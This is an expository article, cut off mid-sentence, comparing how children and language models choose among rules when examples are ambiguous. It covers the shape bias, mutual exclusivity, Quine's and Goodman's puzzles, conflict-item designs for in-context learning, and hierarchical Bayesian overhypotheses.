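# Which feature a learner picks when the examples fit several rules: children learning words and language models

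## When the examples fit more than one rule

Children learning words and computer models learning to classify things both learn from examples that usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a teacher shows a child several red cubes, calling each one a "dax", and several blue spheres, calling each one a "fep". The teacher then shows the child a blue cube. It is a dax if the words name shapes and a fep if they name colours. The child has seen nothing that shows which is right, but most children will still answer. Psychologists have long used such cases to study how children work out what words mean, and machine-learning researchers now use them to test artificial systems. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, ran nearly this test on models that take in pictures as well as text, with a green cube as the dax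 and a yellow sphere as the fep.

Two colours and two shapes make a grid of four cells, and the teacher has filled in two of them.

| | Cube | Sphere |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | dax | ? |
| **Blue** | ? | fep |

If every object is either a dax or a fep, each of the two empty cells has two possible labels, so four rules fit the examples perfectly.

| Rule | Blue cube | Red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Shape: cubes are daxes | dax | fep |
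| Colour: red things are daxes | fep | dax |
| Both: only red cubes are daxes | fep | fep |
| Either: anything red or cubic is a dax | dax | dax |

More red cubes don't help the learner choose a rule, because every red cube fits all four. Only a labelled object from an empty cell helps, and one may not be enough. If the teacher calls a blue cube a dax, that rules out the colour rule and the "both" rule, but the shape rule and the "either" rule still fit, and the learner needs a label on a red sphere to choose between them. Adding size (large or small) as a third feature makes eight kinds of object, and if only two of them are labelled, 64 rules fit. A task is underdetermined when its examples fit two or more rules that disagree on new cases.

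### Quine's rabbit and Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known version of the problem for words. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the linguist points to a rabbit of another colour, asks "Gavagai?" and gets a yes, then asks again in front of an owl and gets a no. Both answers fit the guess, but they also fit "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one, and "Lo, a rabbit time-slice", meaning a brief stage in a rabbit's history. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at its parts. The linguist could try asking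 whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but would first need the local words for "same" and "one". A rival linguist can translate those words differently and keep "rabbit part" consistent with everything the speakers do.

Quine concluded from this that there is no right translation, because no fact settles what the word refers to. A Sacramento State teaching page, *Quine’s Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, distinguishes this claim (indeterminacy) from the weaker claim that the fact exists but there is too little evidence to establish it (underdetermination). The experiments on children and models need only the weaker claim, because they record which guess a learner makes. Linguists also guess, and Quine saw no objective basis for their choice of "rabbit". *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his description of the unspoken maxim behind that choice,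 that a short expression probably refers to a lasting, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against its background.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle is about properties, and it would arise even for someone who never spoke to anyone. Every emerald that a gemologist has examined before some time *t* was green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if no one examines it before *t* and it is blue. The emeralds the gemologist examined are therefore grue as well as green, and they support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization predicts that an emerald not examined before *t* will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

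The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why Goodman thought "grue" couldn't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. "Bleen" is the mirror image of "grue" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green). Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", so for that speaker "green" is the word that mentions a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning shows which predicates are suitable for prediction. Goodman chose between them by their history. "Green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it, or words true of the same things, in many more past predictions. When two hypotheses have equally good records, he favored the one with the better entrenched predicate. This describes how people choose, and Goodman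 thought no deeper justification was available.

Quine's puzzle concerns what a word refers to, and Goodman's concerns which properties a learner may *project*, that is, carry over from examined cases to new ones. They also differ in what further evidence could settle. A rabbit is never present without a rabbit part, so simple yes-or-no questions cannot separate the candidate meanings of "gavagai". For "grue", a deciding case exists but lies in the future, and anyone who waits for it can face a new "grue" with a later date. The dax puzzle is much easier to settle, because the teacher can pick up a blue cube at any moment. Entrenchment does not obviously solve it, though, because "red" and "cube" are both old, well-used words. Goodman's scheme allows for such ties and calls the competing hypotheses "nonprojectible", but a child asked about the blue cube still has to pick one.

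### Inductive bias and defaults

When the examples fit more than one rule, something other than the examples must determine which rule the learner picks. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition and then widen it. Bias in this sense is now usually called *inductive bias*. It might be a built-in limit on the rules the learner can represent, a preference for simple rules, or an effect of earlier learning.

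"Bias" is a neutral term here. A learner with no inductive bias could not generalize at all, as the grid shows. Of the four rules that fit, two make the blue cube a dax (shape and "either") and two make it a fep (colour and "both"). A learner that gave all four equal weight would therefore give the blue cube a 50% chance of being a dax, and the same goes for the red sphere. Adding features does not help, because for any unlabelled cell, exactly half of all the rules that fit make it a dax and half make it a fep.

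A *default*, or default feature preference, is a narrower term for the feature a learner follows when several predict the labels equally well. A child who calls the blue cube a dax, and keeps choosing by shape with other objects and made-up words, has a default of shape over colour. Whether that default is good depends on what the teacher meant by the word.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. A very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's *weights*, determines those probabilities. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights after each batch of predictions to make the words that actually came next more probable. Before it sees any daxes or feps, the model is already acquiring tendencies that could later determine which rule it picks when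 the examples fit more than one.

*In-context learning* happens after training, with the weights fixed. A user types a few labelled examples into the prompt, then one without a label, and the model continues the text with the missing label. Because the examples are few, the model's answer depends heavily on which feature it favours by default. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models sixteen examples per prompt in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*.

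*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights. Even thousands of examples will still fit more than one rule if they all come from the same two cells of the grid. Results about learning from the prompt also may not apply to fine-tuning, or the reverse. Allen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models generalized differently depending on whether the information was in the prompt or stored in the weights.

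*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on written requests paired with good responses, and it often also uses people's ratings of the model's answers. It turns a model that continues text into one that responds to the user's requests. Comparing a model before and after this training could show whether it changes the model's defaults, but clean comparisons are hard to find. For example, the two GPT-3 versions that Si and colleagues compared differed in their pretraining data as well as in instruction tuning.

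### Conflict items

To find a learner's default, researchers teach with examples where the candidate features give the same answer and test with items where they give different answers. These test items are called *conflict items*. In the grid, they are the blue cube and the red sphere.

Researchers usually test this in children with the *novel noun generalization task*. An experimenter shows a new object, says "This is a dax", and asks which of some other objects is also a dax. One has the same shape but a different colour, and another has the same colour but a different shape. Children often choose the one with the same shape, a tendency known as the shape bias. The child has seen only one cell of the grid, so more rules fit than in the version with feps. There are eight, including the rule that everything is a dax.

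Si and colleagues state the design formally for language models. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be two features, each a function that takes a text and returns 0 or 1. In one of their cases *h*₁ is sentiment (positive or negative) and *h*₂ is topic (film or restaurant). Every example in the prompt has a label *y* with *y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*), so the model sees positive film reviews with the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews with the label 0. On every test item *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*), as with a glowing review of a restaurant. If *f*(*x*) is the label the model gives, then

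*h*₁-accuracy = (number of test items with *f*(*x*) = *h*₁(*x*)) ÷ (number of test items).

The researchers used 1,200 test items in each experiment, half with *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0 and half the other way round. Because the two features disagree on every item, their accuracies always add up to 1. A model that followed sentiment on 900 items would score 0.75 for sentiment and 0.25 for topic. The labels were digits because a word like "positive" would reveal which feature was meant. The researchers also shuffled the examples and corrected for any overall bias towards one label, since the order of the examples and the mix of labels in a prompt can both affect a model's answers.

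A score near 0.5 can have several explanations. The model may have no preference, or it may be unable to do the task and be guessing. The "both" and "either" rules also produce this score. For example, a learner using the "either" rule calls every conflict item a fep, which agrees with shape on exactly half of them. In a group of children, 0.5 could also mean that half of them always follow shape and the other half always follow colour. Looking at the results for blue cubes and red spheres separately, and for each child separately, distinguishes most of these cases.

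### What does not count as a default

A lopsided score can also mislead. A child who cannot tell red from blue will call the blue cube a dax every time, even without a preference for shape. Researchers can check for this by teaching each feature on its own. If the child readily learns that red cubes and red spheres are daxes while blue ones are feps, the child could have used colour, and following shape in the ambiguous case was a choice. The same problem arises with models. Si and colleagues concentrated on large versions of GPT-3 mainly because smaller models often did no better than chance on tasks such as natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model that cannot make that judgement will use something simpler, like shared words, whatever its preferences. Inability and preference are not always easy to separate, since a learner may be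 able to pick up a feature but need many more examples to do it.

Researchers can also look inside a model. As it processes an input, a model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. It multiplies each by a fixed amount, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If a probe can recover an object's colour from the activations, the model has represented colour in an easily readable form. That makes it less likely that the model failed to choose a colour rule because it couldn't detect colour, but it doesn't prove that the model uses colour when it picks a label.

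The examples may also justify a preference. If the teacher had included a few blue cubes called daxes and a few red spheres called feps, a learner who followed shape would be learning from the evidence. Si and colleagues compared other ways of steering a model with prompts of this kind, in which some examples fit only one of the two rules.

Repeated examples can favour some rules over others if the learner assumes that the teacher picks daxes at random from all daxes, and feps from all feps, and that the four kinds of object are equally common. Under the shape rule half of all daxes are blue, so seeing only red ones would be a coincidence. Each pair of one red cube and one blue sphere has a probability of 1/4 under the shape rule, 1/4 under the colour rule, and 1/3 under either of the other two rules, "both" and "either". After three pairs the probability is 1/64 under shape or colour and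 1/27 under the other two, which gives the learner some reason to favour "both" or "either". Shape and colour remain exactly tied, however many pairs the learner sees. The assumption of random picking is also false in these experiments, because the researcher leaves two cells empty on purpose.

Once researchers have ruled out both an inability to use the other features and hidden evidence for the chosen one, they can attribute the learner's choice to a default. Three questions about defaults remain open: which ones learners acquire from experience, and from what experience; which ones a teacher or developer can change, and how; and what harm results when a model follows a feature that matched the labels in training but wasn't the one its developers intended.

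## Which property children take a new word to name

In the novel noun generalization task, the experimenter names a new object, then either asks a yes-or-no question about each test object ("Is this a dax?") or has the child choose from two or more of them ("Which of these is a dax?"). Because a single choice could be a guess, the experimenter repeats the procedure with new objects and words, and compares how often the child's choices match the named object in shape with how often guesses would.

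### The 1988 experiment

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published one of the first studies of this kind in 1988. Their participants were two- and three-year-olds and adults, according to a grant summary on Grantome. The researcher showed them a blue wooden U called a dax, then seven other toys. According to Scientific American, some had the dax's shape but were larger or smaller, some had its size but were cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some had its size and texture but a different shape. The researcher either held up one toy and asked whether it was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was. The children most often gave the name to toys of the same shape, even when the texture or size differed. Macmillan's *Shape bias*, a textbook figure adapted from the study, shows the proportion for each toy.

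Landau, Smith and Jones also ran a version in which they named nothing and asked the children which objects were alike. The preference for shape weakened. Smith, Jones and Landau (1996) later wrote in *Naming in young children* that children attended systematically to particular properties when they interpreted a new word, but not when they judged similarity. So something about hearing a noun made the children favour shape, and it was not simply the most eye-catching thing about the toys.

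Children may not need to hear a new noun to choose by shape. In *How specific is the shape bias*, Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom found that two- and three-year-olds favoured shape both when extending a new name and when picking an object of the same kind as the first. According to *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* (2024), an instruction such as "find one that matches" does not have this effect. That makes sense, because two things can match in colour, whereas "another dax" and "the same kind of thing" both refer to what sort of thing the object is. On this reading, children use shape to sort objects into kinds, and a new name is one prompt to do so.

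Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith, concede in their review *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* that the 1988 study's sample size and statistical power fall short of today's standards. But other laboratories have found the same result many times. In one experiment in *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* (2023), 21 children chose among an object with the same shape as the named one, an object with the same grey patches, and a distractor. They chose the shape match on 68 of 84 trials, compared with about 28 expected from guessing.

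### Solid things, soft things and things with eyes

Milk takes the shape of its container, so shape is a poor guide to what "milk" means. In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested whether 24 children about two years old, the youngest aged one year and ten months, allow for this. On some trials the child heard a name for a solid object, such as a copper plumbing fitting, and then chose between the same fitting in white plastic and some pieces of copper. On others the child heard a name for a substance, such as hair gel or hand cream, set out in one pile or several, and then chose between the same substance in a new arrangement and a different substance in the original arrangement.

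With solid objects, children who heard neutral wording ("my blicket") chose by shape 93% of the time. With substances, most choices matched the substance rather than its original arrangement. Among children who heard a grammatical clue ("some stad"), the split was 62% to 38%. This preference was reliably different from chance but much weaker than the one for shape. The 93% may not reflect attention to shape, because the alternative was a handful of fragments, and a child who just preferred a whole object to broken pieces would have scored the same.

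Soja and colleagues were addressing Quine's suggestion that children learn to tell objects from stuff by mastering the grammar that goes with each. English speakers say "a cup" and "two cups" with a *count noun* like "cup", but "some water" and not "two waters" with a *mass noun* like "water". The children in the experiment had barely begun to learn this grammar. They left out words like "a", "the" and "some" before 55% of the count nouns they spoke and 75% of the mass nouns, and one child was not yet talking. The children still treated objects and stuff differently, and whether the experimenter said "a blicket" or "my blicket" made no difference. Soja and colleagues concluded that the distinction guides word learning from early on instead of resulting from it. In a later experiment without names, the children's choices followed a different pattern, as in 1988.

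By the age of three, grammar affects which property children choose. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), summarising the work of Landau's group in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, report that children extend a count noun for an object ("a dax") by shape and an adjective ("a daxy one") by colour or texture. Mass nouns have a more limited effect. According to Kucker and colleagues, "some dax" leads English-speaking children to go by material only if the thing is a non-solid substance, and even then "a dax" can lead them to go by shape.

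Eyes also make a difference, but again only from a certain age. Kucker and colleagues report that two-year-olds learning English go by shape even when the object has googly eyes or wears shoes. Three-year-olds are more cautious with such objects and want several properties to match, including shape and texture. Booth and Waxman put eyes on objects but told children a story in which they were artifacts, things people make for a purpose. The children extended the names as they would for artifacts. Booth and Waxman took this as evidence that children go by what they believe the object is, even when its appearance suggests something else.

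Children's preference for shape can also depend on how many other features count against it. In *It's taking shape*, three-year-olds' preference for shape weakened when the rival object shared two other features with the named one, which would not have happened if they always put shape first.

### What the object is for

In 1978 Dedre Gentner tested whether learners name a device by its looks or by what it does. She taught children the names of two complicated devices, a "jiggy" and a "zimbo". She then showed them a device that looked like the jiggy but gave out jelly beans like the zimbo. In Smith and colleagues' retelling, the younger children uniformly called it a jiggy, even while helping themselves to the jelly beans, but older children and adults did not.

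Smith, Jones and Landau followed this up in 1996 with objects that each had a large base and some smaller parts attached. The "amlas", for example, was a white cork board with red and yellow gears. The test objects were an exact copy, the same parts on a new base, new parts on the same base, and an object that shared neither. In the first experiment, nobody told the three-year-olds and college students what the objects were for. When asked which objects were *like* the amlas, both groups accepted only the copy. When asked which were *amlases*, they also accepted the object with the same parts on a new base, but not the one with new parts on the same base.

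In later experiments the researchers demonstrated a function that needed either the base or the parts. Adults then changed both their names and their judgments of similarity. The three-year-olds changed their judgments of similarity but went on naming as before, which rules out the explanation that they had not understood the function. Making the base bigger did change their naming. Smith and colleagues concluded that naming at this age depends on what they called a dumb attentional mechanism, in which a noun automatically draws the child's attention to the properties that have gone with nouns before and to whatever stands out.

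Researchers have no agreed definition of "shape", which could mean an object's outline, its parts or the way they fit together. The first experiment shows why this matters, since children called the part-matching object an amlas even though its outline differed from the amlas's.

Researchers disagree about whether three-year-olds always ignore function. According to Truxaw (2006), some think function becomes central to word meaning only at about six, while others think this happens earlier. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how much experimenters tell the child. According to *Beyond the Shape of Things* (2021), two- and three-year-olds can go by function if someone both demonstrates and explains it. A child who sees a gadget do something once may not conclude that this is what the gadget is for.

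### Whole objects, kinds and things without names

A child who is deciding between shape and colour has already dismissed many other meanings. "Dax" could have meant the left half of the cube, or the cube and the table together. The *whole-object assumption* is that a new word names the entire thing in view, which rules out Quine's undetached rabbit parts without further reasoning. Soja and colleagues wrote the assumption as a two-step procedure, quoted in Bloom's *Possible names*. If the speaker could be talking about a solid object, the child concludes that the word refers to whole objects of the same type. In a parallel procedure for non-solid substances, the word refers to portions of the same substance. The children who turned down the pieces of copper behaved as the procedure for solid objects predicts.

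The *taxonomic assumption* is that a word covers things of the same type, rather than things that go together in life. Young children who sort pictures into piles tend to put a dog with a bone because the two go together. If they used words that way, "dog" would also cover bones, leads and kennels. *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (Cimpian and Markman, 2005) describes a 1984 experiment in which Markman and Hutchinson tested the assumption. Preschoolers saw a cow and then chose between a pig and some milk. Half of them heard a puppet's word for the cow and were asked to find "another dax", while the rest were asked to find "another one". The children who heard the word chose the pig more often.

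Children also tend to take a new word to name an object they have no name for yet, a tendency called *mutual exclusivity*. When children who know the word "ball" but not "whisk" see one of each and hear "Show me the dax", most hand over the whisk. The same reasoning can override the whole-object assumption. If someone points at a turquoise ball and says "turquoise", a child who already calls it a ball may look for another meaning, such as the colour. This is one way children could learn words for properties and parts, which they tend to learn later than words for objects.

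In *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*, Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues pooled 146 results on mutual exclusivity from 48 papers. The overall effect was d = 1.27 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.55), which is very large for psychology. *d* is the difference between the children's average score and the score expected from guessing, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary from child to child). If the children's scores follow a bell curve, about 90% of them are above the guessing level.

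The effect grows with age. For typically developing children choosing between a familiar and a new object, the fitted line is

*d* = −5.69 + 2.08 × ln(age in months).

That is about 0.9 for a two-year-old and 2.4 for a four-year-old, and it crosses zero at about 15 months. This fits well with a study by Justin Halberda, in which 14-month-olds tended to choose the familiar object, 16-month-olds chose at random, and 17-month-olds chose the new one.

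Experience with language seems to be part of the reason. Lewis and colleagues tested 154 two- and three-year-olds and found that vocabulary size predicted the strength of the effect better than age did. In another experiment, they varied how often children heard the name of the "familiar" object, and hearing it more often made them more likely to give the new word to the new object. The pooled effect for children learning more than one language was only 0.57, and its confidence interval included zero. These children regularly hear two names for one thing, so they have less reason to assume that each thing has just one. However, there were only 12 such results, and the difference from other children was borderline once the researchers allowed for age (p = 0.06).

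A child can choose the right object for a new word without learning the word. Horst and Samuelson found in 2008 that young children who had correctly picked out the new object often could not do so again five minutes later.

### Working out what the speaker meant

Mutual exclusivity could come from reasoning about the speaker rather than from a rule about words. The child could be reasoning that if the speaker had wanted the ball, she would have said "ball". This works only if the speaker knows the word "ball", and three-year-olds take that into account. In one experiment in *The principles of conventionality and contrast in word learning* (2005), a character asked for an object using a word from another language. When the character was bilingual and had been present while the experimenter named the first object, children took the character's word to mean a different object. When the character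 spoke only one language, or had been away during the naming, children did not avoid giving one object both names.

The same kind of reasoning can pick out a property. Suppose a speaker wants to single out a red cube beside a red sphere and a red cone, and says "the dax one". If "dax" meant red, it would fit all three objects and wouldn't help the listener choose. If it meant cube-shaped, it would fit only one. If speakers choose between true descriptions with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects each one fits, the odds of the shape meaning against the colour meaning are 3 to 1, so a listener with no other preference should give shape a probability of 75%. If a blue cube and a green cube replace the sphere and cone, the colour meaning gets the 75% instead, even though the red cube is the same.

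In 2014, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman tested a mathematical version of this idea. They found that preschool children can use informativeness to work out what a new word means, and that adults' judgments closely match the calculated probabilities. Children can't use informativeness in most shape-bias experiments, because the experimenter holds up a single object with no alternatives in view. Every true description is then equally informative, so the child has to rely on a default.

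### How strong the shape bias is across studies

A meta-analysis of the shape bias combines 486 effect sizes from 71 published papers on children aged from 14 months to more than six years. The pooled effect is d = 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.74. If children choose between two objects on each trial and their scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of this size means that the average child picks the shape match about 64% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 71% of children lean towards shape, and the rest have no preference or lean the other way. The tendency is real but far from universal, and it is less than half the size of the mutual exclusivity effect.

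Individual studies can differ greatly from the average. In the experiment with the grey patches, the children's shape choices exceeded their patch choices by 69 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of about 50 points, giving an effect size of about 1.4. The statistic I² measures the share of variation among results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in which children took part. Here it is 0.95, which is very high. Some of the 486 effects came from non-solid substances, where children aren't expected to go by shape, but leaving those out raised the average only to 0.60 and did not reduce I².

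The effects vary so much between papers that the average is little help in predicting what the next study will find. In one version of the analysis, the average effect for Indo-European languages was 0.63 and the variance between papers was 0.52 (a standard deviation of 0.72). If the papers' true effects follow a bell curve, about one in five is below zero, meaning that the children in it tended to avoid the shape match. The narrow confidence interval around 0.55 describes only the uncertainty about the average.

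The researchers tried to explain the variation but mostly could not. Adding age did not improve the statistical model, although individual studies have reported that the bias grows or shrinks with age. The bias may still change as children grow, because experimenters tend to adapt their tasks to the children's age, which could hide a change. English accounted for 405 of the effects, too many for a fair comparison between languages. Children chose by shape less with mass nouns than with count nouns, by 0.73, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence that grammar has an effect still comes from individual experiments.

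The meta-analysis also showed signs of publication bias. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which would happen if journals were more willing to publish small studies with positive results. Differences in method could produce the same pattern, so the test is not conclusive. But the meta-analysis left out unpublished theses, and if the missing studies found smaller effects, the estimate of 0.55 is too high.

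### Whether forced choice creates the preference

Differences in procedure probably account for much of this variation, and Cimpian and Markman argue that one common procedure creates the bias. They were responding to experiments that had found a problem with the cow, the pig and the milk, which is that a pig is both the same kind of thing as a cow and similar in shape. To separate kind from shape, Imai, Gentner and Uchida gave three- and five-year-olds a new name for a carrot and offered them a nail (similar shape), a rabbit (something that goes with carrots) and a potato (another vegetable). The children chose the object with the similar shape on 62% of these trials. They appeared to think the new word meant something like "carrot-shaped thing".

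Cimpian and Markman thought the children might have considered all the answers wrong. A nail is not a carrot, and preschoolers often fail to see that a carrot and a potato are both vegetables. A child who must choose anyway will use the most obvious similarity, and simple drawings of isolated objects make shape very obvious. To test this, Cimpian and Markman showed photographs to 24 children aged three to five. When the objects had simple shapes and stood alone, the children chose the shape match 71% of the time. When the shapes were slightly more complex, or the objects appeared in a natural scene, they chose it between 46% and 54% of the time, no different from guessing.

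In the second experiment, with another 24 children, a blank sheet of paper stood for "none of these". Shape choices fell to about a third, the rate expected from guessing among three options. In the third experiment, the rival object belonged to the same everyday category as the named one but looked different, as two clocks or two shoes can. The averages for all pictures in each experiment were as follows.

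| Rival to the shape match | "None of these" allowed? | Shape match | Rival | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same broad category (birthday cake and pie) | No | 54% | 46% | |
| Same broad category (birthday cake and pie) | Yes | 33% | 10% | 57% |
| Same everyday category (two clocks) | No | 28% | 72% | |

The third row is strong evidence for Cimpian and Markman. When children can see that two things are of the same kind, they put kind ahead of shape, and in a fourth experiment they still favoured the match in kind when they were allowed to choose neither object. The second row is harder to interpret. The children usually declined to extend the word at all because they did not think a similar shape was enough for it to apply, so many of the choices in the first experiment were probably reluctant. But when they did pick an object, shape was still their best guess, and they picked the shape match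 about three times as often as the other. Comparing shape choices with a guessing level of one third hides this preference.

A forced choice can show which of two answers a child prefers, but not whether the child would accept both. Kucker and colleagues describe what happens when children hear a new name for something soft that can change its shape. Children who must choose between an object of the same shape and one of the same material go by shape, but they accept both objects when they can answer yes or no about each one separately. An experimenter who used only the forced choice would conclude that material did not matter to the children.

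Smith and Samuelson (2006), in *An attentional learning account of the shape bias*, replied to Cimpian and Markman, and to Booth, Waxman and Huang, who accepted that the bias exists but attributed it to conceptual knowledge. Smith and Samuelson clarified their own account, in which children learn to attend to shape, and their interpretation of the disputed data. They also traced the dispute to a deeper disagreement about whether thinking is separate from perceiving and acting. If it is not, a child's choices would be expected to change with the pictures and the question.

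The two sides were also studying partly different things. Cimpian and Markman used familiar objects like cakes and clocks, which the children could already name and knew a lot about. The 1988 experiment used unfamiliar toys and included yes-or-no questions, so a child could reject all of them. Kucker and colleagues now describe the shape bias as a first guess about a new category, which children refine as they learn more about the things in it. Cimpian and Markman's results fit that weaker claim quite well, but they count against the stronger claim that young children take the word "cat" to mean anything shaped like a cat.

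Even the first guess depends on small details of the session. Samuelson and Horst found in 2007 that children who warmed up by matching a rubber duck to another duck were likely to choose by shape afterwards, while those who warmed up with balls of modelling dough paid more attention to material. In a 2014 study by Perry, Samuelson and Burdinie, 16-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually encounter soft, messy food, handled the test substances more and chose by material more often than those at an ordinary table.

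## How children come to prefer shape

American children who are just beginning to talk show no consistent preference for shape when they hear a new noun, but they usually show one by the age of two. In the months between, they learn names for everyday things such as cups, balls and spoons, and things that share one of these names usually share a shape as well. Linda Smith, Susan Jones and Barbara Landau, the psychologists behind the 1988 experiment, suspected that the preference arises because learning these names teaches children to pay attention to shape, which in turn helps them learn more names. If so, teaching such names to younger children should make the preference appear earlier.

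### Teaching the preference early

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, studied 16 children aged 17 months. Once a week for seven weeks, they taught half of the children four made-up names: "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. An experimenter, a parent and the child played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out an object of a different shape that matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture, said "Oh, that's not a dax", and put it away. The sessions added up to about two hours and 20 minutes of play. The other eight children had no training.

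In the eighth week, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it and asked the child to find another. The child chose from three new objects, one that matched the named object only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. In the ninth week, the test used new names, such as "veet" and "gazzer", for objects unlike any in the training. A child who guessed would pick the shape match 33% of the time. The trained children picked it 88% of the time for the taught names and 70% of the time for the new ones. The untrained children picked it 36% and 34% of the time.

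The two tests measure different things. A child who has learned what shape zups are can recognise a zup she has never seen before. This is a *first-order generalization*, which covers only one category. To guess which other things a new word like "veet" applies to, she needs a *second-order generalization* about categories in general, which is that things with the same name tend to have the same shape.

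A second experiment tested which parts of the training were necessary. It involved 24 more children of the same age and ran for six weekly sessions. One group had the same training as before. Another played with the same pairs but heard only phrases like "here is one, here is another". A third group heard names, but the researchers had rearranged the objects so that two names went with a colour and two with a texture.

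| Group (eight children in each) | Shape choices when a training object was named | Shape choices when a new object was named |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: names for shape categories | 88% | 70% |
| Experiment 1: no training | 36% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: names for shape categories | 66% | 65% |
| Experiment 2: shape categories without names | 62% | 32% |
| Experiment 2: names for colour and texture categories | 67% chose by the taught property | 34% |

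All the trained groups learned how the training categories worked. Even the children who had heard no names went by shape when the experimenter later named one of the training objects. But only the children who had learned names for shape categories favoured shape with new objects. Smith and colleagues concluded that children need to learn names for the categories, not just sort things by shape, before they form the second-order generalization.

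The training also seemed to affect what the children learned at home. On checklists their parents filled in, the trained children in the first experiment gained an average of 41.4 object names over eight weeks, and the untrained children gained 13.8. Both groups had started with fewer than 20, and they did not differ in how many other words they learned. The second experiment makes it less likely that the trained children gained more only because parents who watched the training began naming more things at home. Parents of the colour-and-texture group heard just as much naming, but their children had fallen behind the shape-trained children in object names by the fifth session. The children trained without names had fallen behind by the seventh.

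With only eight children in a group, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The published statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 54% to 86% for the 70% figure and roughly 10 to 45 words for the difference in vocabulary gains. (The paper prints the same test statistic, t = 5.44, for new names in both experiments, although the averages differ. If that is a misprint, the interval for the 70% figure may be wrong.) Chance alone is unlikely to explain the effects, since the second experiment found the same pattern in new children. The vocabulary result is less secure than the laboratory choices because it depends on reports from parents who had seen what their child was being taught. The categories were also unusually tidy. Most real categories of objects are only partly about shape, so children may take much longer to learn the same lesson outside the laboratory.

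Studies that did not train children also link the preference to vocabulary. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes one that followed children over time while their parents kept diaries of new words. The children's attention to shape grew with the number of nouns they knew. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2010), in *Knowledge as Process*, combined individual children's results from many experiments and found a correlation of 0.60 between the number of artifact names a child used and how often the child extended new names for solid objects by shape. Perry and Samuelson (2011), in *The Shape of the Vocabulary Predicts the Shape of the Bias*, found that the make-up of a child's vocabulary predicts how that child will extend new nouns.

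None of these correlations can show whether learning nouns leads to attention to shape or the reverse, and Smith's theory predicts both. The training experiments are better evidence because the researchers decided which children learned which words. Some evidence from outside these experiments also suggests that children can show one of the two kinds of generalization without the other. *Late talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities* (2024) reports that children who are slow to start talking used shape to extend names they had been taught, but not unfamiliar names.

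### Overhypotheses

Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", called beliefs about what categories in general are like *overhypotheses*. In his example, someone empties several bags from a stack of bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. A single black marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the rest of that bag is black, although it would have been weak evidence without the earlier bags. The belief that each bag is all one colour is an overhypothesis. So is the belief that things with the same name share a shape, with names in place of bags.

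Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, worked out mathematically how a learner could acquire such a belief. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a *prior*, and then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what the learner saw. The model is hierarchical because it does this at two levels at once, for each bag and for bags in general. For marbles of several colours it is

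α ~ Exponential(λ)

β ~ Dirichlet(1)

θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ)

yᵢ | nᵢ ~ Multinomial(θᵢ)

The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from". θᵢ is the true mix of colours in bag *i*, and *yᵢ* is the number of marbles of each colour when someone draws *nᵢ* marbles from that bag. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way of giving probabilities to different mixes. β is the mix across the whole stack, and α controls how closely each bag resembles the stack. When α is small, most bags are nearly all one colour, and when it is large, every bag has about the same mix as the stack. Before seeing any marbles, the learner treats every value of β as equally likely and expects α to be about λ, which Kemp and colleagues set to 1.

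When this model is applied to words, each name is a bag and each object with that name is a marble. Every feature has its own α and β. A learner with a low α for shape and a high α for colour has a shape bias.

Suppose there are ten shapes and ten colours, all equally common, and a child sees one red cube called a dax. The probability that the next dax has the same value of a feature as this one is

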